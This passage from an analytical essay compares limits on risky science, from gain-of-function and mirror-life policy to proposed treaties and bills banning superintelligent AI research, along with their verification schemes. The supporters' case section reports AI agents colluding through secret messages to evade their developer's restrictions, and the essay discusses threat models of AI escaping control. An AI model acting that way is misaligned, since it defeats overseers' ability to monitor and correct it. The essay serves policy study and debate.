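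According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the replacement that the White House issued in May 2024 dropped the phrase "gain of function" as too vague and referred instead to "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". It came closer than any other version to satisfying both sides. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter control, gave it an A minus and found it clearer than the old guidance. Scientists who worried about impeding useful research were largely optimistic too. Nobody found out how well it worked, because President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

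### Tuberculosis on the list

The 2025 order introduced the seven outcomes and suspended federally funded work that might lead to them. By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. Twelve of those fell under a clause about making an agent resistant to useful treatments. In most of the suspended tuberculosis studies, researchers were looking for the genes that already let the bacterium survive antibiotics or evade the immune system, and in some they were trying to weaken the bacterium.

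Treatment Action Group has an obvious interest in this research, but its complaint is hard to dismiss. Tuberculosis kills more people than any other single infectious agent, but it is unlikely to cause a runaway epidemic because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it. The group also cites a *Washington Post* report that NIH reviewers had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe, and that the agency's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added them to the list anyway. If that is right, the vague wording doesn't fully explain the mistake, because specialists had read the same words and excluded those studies.

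The order's successor, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for the most dangerous work outright. Its seven outcomes are

1. making an agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making it resist treatment or evade detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
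6. making a host population more susceptible;
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Much ordinary microbiology involves one of these, so whether the policy covers a project depends almost entirely on the second condition, that the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Under the policy, such consequences may affect public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, and may include an information hazard. Its examples include losses in tourism. Work that merely has the potential for a listed outcome counts if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if the outcome is possible but highly unlikely. This test makes the policy more precise about the outcome in the laboratory, but not about the damage that might follow.

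The new policy is deliberately broad. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones look at what the research could lead to. A list can't include a virus that nobody has made yet. A list of human diseases would also have missed the Australian mousepox experiment, which alarmed people because of what it implied about smallpox. The policy states that it does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures, and it leaves most purely computational work alone.

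But a broad test needs a trusted person to apply it, and the first to apply this one is the scientist seeking funding, who must certify in writing whether her project meets the definition. If an experiment unexpectedly meets it, she must stop and report it within 24 hours. She can lose federal funding for up to five years if she fails to recognise the problem. In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, the immunologist Gigi Gronvall objects that researchers can't always predict a result, which is why they do the experiment. Lipsitch, a critic of risky virology, thinks the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten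 oversight of foreign collaboration*, the microbiologists' society ASM says the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

Agencies had until November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. According to 虎嗅网, NIH said the 40 projects it suspended in 2025 would remain suspended in the meantime, including some that study antibodies and use no pathogen directly.

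The policy withdraws funding rather than imposing prison terms, but American virologists have faced criminal charges under other laws. Houghton and Allen (2026), in *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them*, describe the arrest in June of Vincent Munster and Claude Kwe, who work at an NIH laboratory in Montana. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to smuggle mpox samples into the country and lying to border agents. FBI tests confirmed that the virus in the samples was inactivated. The case was still pending in July. Lying to border agents is an offence for anyone, but a former head of the government's centre for emerging infections recalled that lapses of this kind had led to reprimands, not arrests.

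### Organisms nobody has made

Living things build their proteins and DNA from molecules that come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build one without strong evidence that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. One of the 38, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

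The danger from mirror organisms is entirely theoretical. Nobody has made one, and the 38 scientists who gave the warning thought it was at least a decade away. Before the bird flu experiments, by contrast, laboratory accidents and influenza pandemics had both happened. The scientists' case for stopping is persuasive mainly because we would lose so little. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell, and the 38 wanted that research to continue.

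It is hard to decide where research towards mirror cells should stop. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to assemble proteins, would make mirror drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. In 2025 an advisory committee to UNESCO recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on mirror cells, while biologists continued to debate whether mirror ribosomes should be off limits too. Some scientists think any ban is premature, and as of September 2026 no government had legislated, according to 虎嗅网.

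The American policy of 2026 refuses federal money for mirror life, but only through a footnote to the first of its seven outcomes, under which making an agent more harmful includes "creation of mirror organisms". The policy doesn't define the term, but a ribosome isn't an organism, so work on a mirror ribosome seems to be allowed, though a cautious university lawyer might disagree.

### Judges in their own cause

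Apart from the British and Chinese offences, scientists wrote the clearest of these limits, but scientists who set such limits are judging work in which they have a stake. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy praised the biologists for considering the consequences of their work but complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers of Asilomar had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes largely off the agenda, so the meeting dealt with the risks that biologists felt most competent to manage.

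He Jiankui's case reflects worse on self-regulation. Scientists at an international summit had declared in 2015 that creating gene-edited babies would be irresponsible at that stage. Several American researchers learned of He's plans beforehand, and some urged him to stop, but none warned the public. The norm was clear and widely shared, but enforcing it still depended on someone being willing to report a colleague.

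Defenders of self-regulation can reply that scientists sometimes restrict their own work. Berg postponed his own experiment, and Adamala abandoned her own project. Scientists also make fewer mistakes about what a definition covers. A working geneticist would not have drafted a bill against cloning molecules, and the NIH reviewers who cleared the tuberculosis studies knew what those studies involved.

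The reply is a good argument for letting scientists draft the wording of a limit. It is weaker on whether to have a limit at all, because scientists accept limits most easily when they have little to lose. The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted only months, and few careers depended on mirror cells. Influenza researchers, whose laboratories did depend on the disputed experiments, paused for a year in 2012 and then wanted to resume.

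NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has made a similar complaint about funding agencies, writing that under the 2026 policy they will no longer judge their own work. A single independent board, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, is to review doubtful projects. But under the policy, the funding agencies set up the board and can reject its recommendations.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further in handing the decision to outsiders. In 1976 its council halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to decide whether the experiments should go ahead. The residents spent months questioning scientists on both sides and concluded that the research could proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards. The council made these terms law in February 1977. Biotechnology companies later settled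 in Cambridge in large numbers, and having rules that told them what they were allowed to do may have helped.

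## Proposals to outlaw research on superintelligent AI

Nobody has built a superintelligent AI or a mirror bacterium, but the proposed laws against superintelligence would restrict much more research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United States and Britain have since introduced their own bills, amid fears that powerful systems will escape human control. All three proposals are hazard-based, since their sponsors think superintelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The treaty goes beyond banning the construction of superintelligence and would also ban research into how it might be built.

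### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty. The paper defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Regulators can't safely wait to see whether a system meets that definition, so the treaty mostly regulates how much computation a developer uses to train the system, which can be measured in advance.

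The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for some near-leading models in mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, the standard AI chip in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 that year, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

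Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to create superintelligence. This would include a company that trained an oversized model to translate novels. American prosecutors who charge someone with teaching bomb-making have to prove what the teacher intended or knew, but here the size of the computation would replace that proof.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. Below the Council, a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would run the system day to day.

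### Controlled and prohibited research

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine the checks on whether countries are complying. It lists four kinds:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would make it much more capable or greatly reduce the computation it needs;
- ways to train AI on scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or to get round the limits on training;
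- advances in manufacturing AI chips and their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the Technical Body would classify this research as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and opened it to the division's review. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research. Because the article leaves the classification to the division, a scientist could tell from the treaty that her work was restricted, but not whether she could continue it.

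The ban on undermining verification could also cause trouble for critics of the treaty. Suppose a computer scientist discovers that a country could hide a large training run from the inspectors. Her paper might help a country cheat, but voters would also learn from it that the treaty doesn't work. Howard Morland made a similar argument for publishing his article on the hydrogen bomb, and Judge Warren rejected it.

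The treaty would permit and encourage research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as it did not advance general cognitive ability. This exemption would protect much useful science, and it addresses the complaint that a ban on superintelligence would stop AI from helping doctors.

A researcher may not know whether her work is permitted or prohibited. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. They tested it mainly on machine translation, which looks like a specific application. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer as an example of the sudden advance they fear most. Under their proposed treaty, the team might have begun with exempt research and ended with a prohibited discovery. The draft makes some provision for this by requiring each country to set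 up a secure system for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries.

### Teaching, publishing and the thirty-day rule

Countries that joined the treaty would promise not to "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", and Article VIII lists funding, hosting, supervising, "teaching" and "publishing" among the ways of doing so. The promise would bind governments, so a professor would be at risk only if her country wrote the same prohibition into its own law, though Scher and colleagues suggest that national efforts could start with publication and funding.

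The list is long for a practical reason. A company in one country might hire an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, and the list is meant to make each government responsible for its part. But teaching and publishing usually have no such connection to a particular project. A lecture on an efficient training method informs every student, including those who want to use it for permitted work, and the article requires no proof that the lecturer wanted anyone to build a superintelligence.

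The word "encourage" is riskier still. If a national law copied it, prosecutors might use it against someone who merely argued that the research should resume, but not against someone who argued for keeping the ban. The restriction would then depend on the speaker's viewpoint rather than the hazard of the research. American courts would almost certainly protect the first speaker, but the treaty is meant for every country, including many whose courts would not protect such speech.

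The Director-General could also change the limits on computation or the definition of restricted research immediately if he thought that waiting posed a security risk. A laboratory might then have to stop an experiment that had been legal the day before. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

Emergency powers like this exist elsewhere. The US attorney general can ban a new drug for two years, far longer than thirty days, but must first publish a notice and wait a month, which gives sellers time to learn that the law is changing. The treaty's rule would be easier to defend if researchers could not be punished for violating a change they hadn't heard about.

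### Why the treaty restricts ideas

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it is necessary here because limiting computation alone would not stop AI from improving. Researchers could still find algorithms that do more with the same amount of computation.

Their main argument rests on a historical trend they cite, in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take fewer than 10²², the level at which monitoring begins, in a little over four years. After five years, it would take 10²⁴ divided by 243, or about 4 × 10²¹.

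Sixteen H100s would be exempt from monitoring. They need an estimated week to perform 10²² operations, and would need nearly two years to perform 10²⁴. After five more years of progress, their owner could use them to produce a system as capable as the one from the two-year run in about three days.

A single discovery could bring that day closer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would shorten the wait from 4.2 years to 2.4.

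If the trend continues, the arithmetic correctly gives the time when monitoring would start to fail, but secretly building a superintelligence might not be possible until later. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ partly because they expect systems trained at that scale with 2025 algorithms to be safe. If systems became dangerous only at a level of capability that would take 10²⁷ operations today, it would be about ten and a half years before anyone could reach that level below the monitoring line.

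Instead of restricting research, regulators could keep lowering the limit on computing power, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues think this may be impossible and would be morally undesirable. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis presents a similar choice between restricting a few researchers now and watching everybody later. Avoiding that surveillance seems to be the treaty's best argument for restricting ideas, but the argument depends on the research ban staying narrow, and Scher and colleagues expect it to be "somewhat broad within AI".

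### Interviews, job checks and crimes against humanity

Each country would have to create or empower an agency to explain the rules to people in neighbouring fields and impose penalties "proportionate to the severity of the violation" but heavy enough to deter. Article IX doesn't set a maximum. It also applies the penalties to "restricted" research, a term that includes controlled research, which scientists may lawfully do under supervision. This is probably a drafting error, but it would be a serious one in a criminal law.

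American and Chinese officials could interview anyone who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on closely related ones. The researcher's own government could attend the interviews to prevent misconduct. Officials could also monitor where former researchers worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can advance the most capable AI. They estimate that the top companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and they cite an Amazon executive who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. If discoveries came from outside the top companies, officials would have to watch far more people or accept missing some.

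One precedent these proposals cite, the International Science and Technology Center, is fairly humane. Founded in 1994, it paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they wouldn't sell their skills to another country. A government that outlaws someone's profession arguably owes her at least comparable support.

In a footnote, Scher and colleagues make another, much harsher suggestion, that governments may wish to explore extending "crimes against humanity" to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence at the expense of the people of Earth. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, now reserves the term for acts such as murder, enslavement, torture and persecution committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

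The footnote covers only deliberate conduct, and someone who knowingly tried to kill everyone would deserve the label. But nearly everyone working towards superintelligence says they expect it to benefit people. If a court adopted the treaty's assumption about anyone who exceeds the training limits, it could convict a researcher of trying to kill everyone without evidence of her intent. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the court, so the idea is far from becoming law.

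### Twenty-eight ways to check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026), by one of the treaty's drafters, lists 28 methods governments could use to check that other countries are obeying a research ban. Eight of them, including whistleblowers, search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors, are for finding secret projects. Twelve are mainly for watching organisations already known to have the necessary skills, for example by having AI review their code or posting full-time auditors in their offices. Five would check what monitored chips are doing, and three would keep dangerous systems, algorithms and data from spreading.

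Two of the methods apply directly to scientific papers. High-risk organisations and researchers would have to register their research plans in advance and submit their results for review before publishing them. The second requirement is a prior restraint, and Scher cites American laws on nuclear and patent secrecy as precedents. But nuclear secrecy covers a fairly stable subject, while reviewers of AI papers would have to judge whether a new idea might one day make a general system more capable.

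Scher also describes a gap in the system. An earlier analysis of two leading models found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The treaty would let people own twice that much without supervision, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips and would then be easier to catch.

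A ban would have to rely largely on deterrence. Scher informally estimates that if governments made this research a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Most people obey the law, investors avoid illegal businesses, and the work would carry a stigma. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

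The effect of such a fall depends on how progress responds to effort. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, monitoring would remain useful for decades. But when most researchers leave a field, those who remain can concentrate on the most promising ideas, so progress might fall by less than effort. The table shows how long it would take, under two simple assumptions, for something that needs 10²⁴ operations today to need fewer than 10²².

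| Effort that continues | Years if progress is proportional to effort | Years if progress follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 42 | 13 |
| 1% | 420 | 42 |

Even in the most pessimistic of these results, a ban would triple the time available. That would be a substantial benefit if the extra years led to a way of making superintelligence safe.

The table assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing much of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. Software is easy to copy, and the threat of prison doesn't deter it. A secret project might then need only chips and a capable model, in which case neither stigma nor interviews would slow it much.

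Scher warns that bad actors could misuse some of his methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He leaves open which research a treaty should ban, but the risk of misuse is hard to separate from that question. Lie detector tests would be unpleasant for a few hundred people who had trained the largest systems, but intolerable if every graduate student in machine learning had to take them. Testing all those students would also yield little information, since scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

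### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill mainly concerns AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, whereas the treaty is meant to last only until researchers can build superintelligence safely.

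The bill's definition of superintelligent AI seems to have changed between the early summary and the introduced version. The summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a user could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced applies to systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The second wording is better, since a system could match an average person at many tasks without being superintelligent in any ordinary sense. But "most tasks" remains unclear until someone decides which tasks to count.

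A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. As with the treaty's similar definition, nobody can safely test whether a system meets it.

The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Developers can count operations before they start, so this part of the bill is about as precise as Britain's ban on implanting cloned embryos. By MIRI's reasoning, the threshold would not stay effective for long. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a developer could get the same capability with a tenth of the computation in just over two years.

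The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

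Taken literally, this part of the bill would outlaw products already in use. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". A person can also use a chatbot to deceive someone, and chatbots sometimes state falsehoods that their training should have led them to avoid. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but a prosecutor would apply the text, not that assurance. The wording resembles that of the cloning bills that covered every cell and molecule.

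The criminal penalties also apply to recklessness. In American law, a reckless person knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. This is a lower standard than intent, which matters because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A company that trains a large model usually knows the model might be good at hacking or deception. A jury would then have to decide whether the risk was justified to determine whether the company was reckless.

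Still, supporters have a good reason for the recklessness standard. Hardly anyone who builds a superintelligence will intend a disaster, so a law that required intent would miss almost everyone it was meant to stop. It would be fairer to combine recklessness with a precisely defined act, such as exceeding a computation limit or ignoring a failed safety test, than with a list of traits that existing models already have.

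An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving it.

### Papers, lectures and safety research under the bill

The bill's prohibitions, as Reason describes them, cover developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system. A mathematician who publishes a more efficient training method does none of these things, and neither does a lecturer who explains it. Under that wording, the bill threatens speech far less than the treaty's clause on teaching and publishing does.

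Researchers could still be liable indirectly, because under general federal law anyone who intentionally helps another person commit a crime is guilty of it too. A professor who designed a training method for a company she knew was building a banned system could be convicted as its accomplice. Her legal risk would be much lower if she published the same method in a journal, even if the company then used it. Congress drew a similar distinction for bomb-making instructions.

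Scientists who study dangerous behaviour would have a more immediate problem. To learn why models deceive people, they need a model that does so, which on a literal reading they could not possess. A foundation that funded the work could also be liable. The early summary would have the new department monitor dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal, but it lists no exemption for outside researchers. The treaty's provisions are more careful, letting the Technical Body authorise training for safety evaluations even above the treaty's strictest limit.

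This is an odd result for a law based on hazard, because a theorist could publish an algorithm that made superintelligence easier to build, while a colleague trying to make existing models more honest might need legal advice. The sponsors could fix this with a short exemption for supervised safety research, and they seem to have little reason to object to one.

In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. According to Reason, the existing bill uses the term once and never defines it. A separate bill would need a definition that distinguishes a system that improves itself from an engineer who uses AI to find a bug, and much of the work at AI companies now falls between the two.

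### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond. ControlAI warns that such systems could cause human extinction.

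Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, put forward by an individual member rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law, mainly because the government controls most of Parliament's time. The government has refused to support a ban, so the bill is more useful for forcing ministers to discuss the subject than for changing the law.

A British ban would also do little by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the leading Chinese company caught up. Britain has important AI laboratories, but their owners could move the work abroad more easily than the whole American industry could.

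### The supporters' case

The supporters' most effective argument rests on the companies' own promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised in some form to stop or delay development if their systems became too dangerous for their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors, so it may break its promise even if its managers made it sincerely. A law that stopped all the companies at once would remove that excuse.

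There is also evidence that developers can't fully control their existing systems. In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, exchanged secret messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. Casar complains that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" and argues that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take.

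Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. With eight billion people alive, that is 800 million expected deaths, and even a 1% chance would mean 80 million. By comparison, the highest estimate for a bird flu laboratory in the earlier calculation was 1.6 million a year.

These probabilities are weaker evidence than they look. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. The respondents also had no past cases on which to base their estimates, unlike the epidemiologists who counted laboratory infections. The July incident supports one step in the argument, that AI agents can evade their developers' restrictions. Nothing comparable supports the last step, in which a system overpowers every government that tries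 to stop it. Supporters can fairly reply that evidence of that step would come too late to act on.

That reply supports a halt to the largest training runs better than it supports a ban on papers. If the fears prove mistaken, a developer can resume training in a few years with better chips. A government can also lift a ban on research, but by then many of the people who might have shown the fears were mistaken will have left the field.

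### The critics' case

Reason's main objection is that the American bill would punish people for what their systems might lead to, rather than for any harm they had done. Governments already arrest people for having unlicensed bombs that haven't exploded, but the danger of a bomb is well understood. The claim that a system "could lead to" superintelligence is a prediction about other people's future research, and a defendant would have great difficulty proving it false.

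Reason magazine cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Reason takes this to show that the bill would criminalise the leading laboratories' existing models, while Casar sees it as the reason to legislate quickly. Both can be right, since a trait can be both common and dangerous.

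The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave its mock "Luddite Award" for 2015 to people who warned of an AI apocalypse. It argued that such warnings could turn the public and politicians against research that would make people healthier and richer. Its confidence that very powerful AI was far off now looks misplaced, but its concern about losing useful research still holds. The treaty's exemption for medical applications reduces that loss but can't prevent it entirely, since general-purpose systems do medical research too.

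Others worry about losing a race to build superintelligence. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he opposes international control of AI. The treaty's drafters also think a country that stopped alone would soon be overtaken, but they disagree that the first country to build a superintelligence would win, because it makes little difference who builds it first if nobody can control it.

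Some critics share the sponsors' fears but disagree with their remedy. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The group's chief executive had earlier urged the American and Chinese presidents to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

The treaty also raises fears of authoritarian government, since it would let officials track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues admit the risk but think the present course is worse, because a handful of people who controlled a superintelligence could rule permanently. To anyone who doubts that such a system is close, however, the treaty would do definite harm through surveillance to prevent a speculative dictatorship.

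### Building a machine and explaining one

The American bill and the treaty differ most over acts that don't involve a dangerous machine. The table compares how each would treat the same researcher, assuming her country adopted the treaty's terms into law.

| What she does | Draft treaty | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a general-purpose system with 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited | Paused, then allowed only with a charter |
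| Trains one with 5 × 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited | Allowed unless it is superintelligent or shows a precursor trait |
| Keeps an existing model that can deceive people | Allowed, within the limits on chips and further training | Apparently prohibited |
| Publishes a much more efficient way to train general-purpose AI | Restricted, and forbidden if officials class it as prohibited | Apparently allowed, unless she means to help someone break the law |
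| Teaches that method to students | The same | The same |
| Publishes an essay arguing that superintelligence would be safe | Allowed, unless a court stretched the word "encourage" | Allowed |

Laws against the acts in the first two rows are the easiest to justify. A very large training run is expensive and visible, and stopping it leaves everyone free to discuss what it would have produced. The scientists at Asilomar likewise postponed certain experiments without forbidding anyone to write about recombinant DNA.

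A method for training AI is harder to classify because it is an idea that, once written as code, is also most of a working system. MIRI's calculation gives a good reason to restrict some methods, and some publications, such as a recipe for nerve gas, are too dangerous to allow. But a more efficient algorithm does not lead directly to a weapon as the recipe does. Many further steps would have to succeed first, and the algorithm has many harmless uses. A defensible rule would at least have to name the methods it covered, which the treaty's drafters have not yet done.

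### Who decides, and what would satisfy them

The treaty has a mixed result on the four questions from the opening section. It names the acts it forbids, from training to teaching, but officials could change which research is restricted without notice.

The draft's stated reason for banning research does not depend on what a researcher concludes. Scientists would have to stop a banned experiment whether they believed superintelligence would be wonderful or fatal. The real test would be whether the ban also stopped the American or Chinese military from doing that experiment. The draft gives inspectors less physical access to facilities that are sensitive for national security, and Scher and colleagues concede that countries might see such differences as unfair. If governments secretly continued work for which they imprisoned civilians, their warnings about extinction would be hard to believe.

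The two countries that control the Executive Council would also have a stake in the outcome, since they lead the world in AI and a ban could help them keep that lead. Article VIII lets researchers ask officials to clarify or change the boundary, but they could not appeal a refusal to an independent judge. The American bill has an advantage here, since a defendant would get a jury trial in an ordinary court and could argue that the law violated the First Amendment.

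Neither proposal would punish people for their opinions. A developer who renounced superintelligence would still have to shut down the system, and anyone could publicly praise superintelligence without penalty as long as they built nothing. Under the treaty, however, officials could keep interviewing former researchers and checking where they worked, even if their research had been legal at the time and they had stopped the day the ban began. These researchers would be monitored for what they knew, so they could not end the surveillance by obeying the law.

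## How to tell a real danger from a pretext

Governments that persecute scientists usually say they are preventing harm. Soviet prosecutors accused Vavilov of sabotaging agriculture, and Turkish prosecutors accused people who had signed a petition of promoting terrorism. But governments with good reasons to stop an experiment cite harm too, so the stated reason does little to distinguish a real danger from a pretext. It helps more to know what evidence the government showed, who could check it, and whether the scientist could have known in advance what was forbidden.

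### Trusting neither scientists nor officials completely

Evans and colleagues looked for a way to censor the most dangerous biology without giving governments an excuse to censor whatever they like. They begin with scientific autonomy, the view that scientists should decide what to study and publish. They argue that neither the value of knowledge for its own sake nor the cures it leads to can support an absolute right to do so, because neither would always outweigh the harm from publishing an easy way to make something as deadly as smallpox.

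Evans and colleagues warn against letting officials restrict research whenever its expected harms outweigh its expected benefits. They think this could become "an alibi for authoritarianism", because repressive governments already justify censorship by pointing to the dangers of what they censor.

Even honest officials would tend to restrict too much. If officials allow a risky project, everyone will blame them if it leads to an outbreak, but hardly anyone will thank them if it leads to a cure ten years later. They therefore have an incentive to overestimate harms and underestimate benefits. If officials supply the probabilities for calculating expected deaths from the bird flu experiments, they may overestimate those probabilities for the same reason. An unpredictable regulator also discourages projects it would have allowed.

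Evans and colleagues reject two simple fixes. Giving scientific freedom extra weight would still leave officials to decide how much. They think requiring compelling evidence before anyone censors research would only delay the chilling effect. They seem too quick to dismiss the evidence requirement, since a burden of proof does restrain officials if someone else judges whether they have met it.

Evans and colleagues propose that someone else should judge. Their first safeguard is the separation of powers, which in free speech law lets independent courts strike down what elected politicians enact. The US biosecurity board that reviewed the bird flu papers had no such independence. NIH chose its members and also funded the kind of research they reviewed, and in 2014 it dismissed the board's founding members just as concern about that research was growing. This suggests the opposite bias from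 the one Evans and colleagues mainly fear, because an agency that funds research usually wants it to continue. A reviewing body needs independence both from officials who would be blamed for a disaster and from those who would lose a project.

The second safeguard is strict scrutiny, the standard American courts apply when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that the restriction serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored, and is the least restrictive way to achieve that interest. Courts are more lenient with rules about the time, place or manner of speech. Evans and colleagues would apply a similar scale to research, under which officials would need a stronger justification to suppress a finding than to refuse a grant.

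### Which harms should count

Safeguards of this kind leave open which dangers a government may cite. Evans and colleagues address that question with a theory the philosopher Thomas Scanlon published in 1972 and later revised. Scanlon compared a ban on bomb-making instructions with a ban on calls for revolution. Both might prevent the same amount of violence, but people who regard themselves as free and equal could agree to the first because it leaves them able to make up their own minds. They could reasonably refuse the second because the state would be deciding which arguments they may hear, for fear that they would be persuaded.

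On this theory, a government may restrict a method for starting a pandemic but not a finding that would embarrass it. Evans and colleagues cite officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency who tried in 2003 to suppress data on global warming. The supposed danger was that people would believe the data and demand action.

Somebody still has to decide which objections are reasonable. Evans and colleagues answer that everyone in the debate about dangerous biology already agrees that indiscriminate killing is bad. That is a fair answer, but it covers only the kind of harm. People who agree that a harm would be terrible can still disagree about whether it is likely. On Scanlon's theory, human extinction from superintelligent AI clearly counts as a harm, however small its probability, and so does passing missile designs to an enemy, even when the person accused of it is innocent.

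### The test in human rights law

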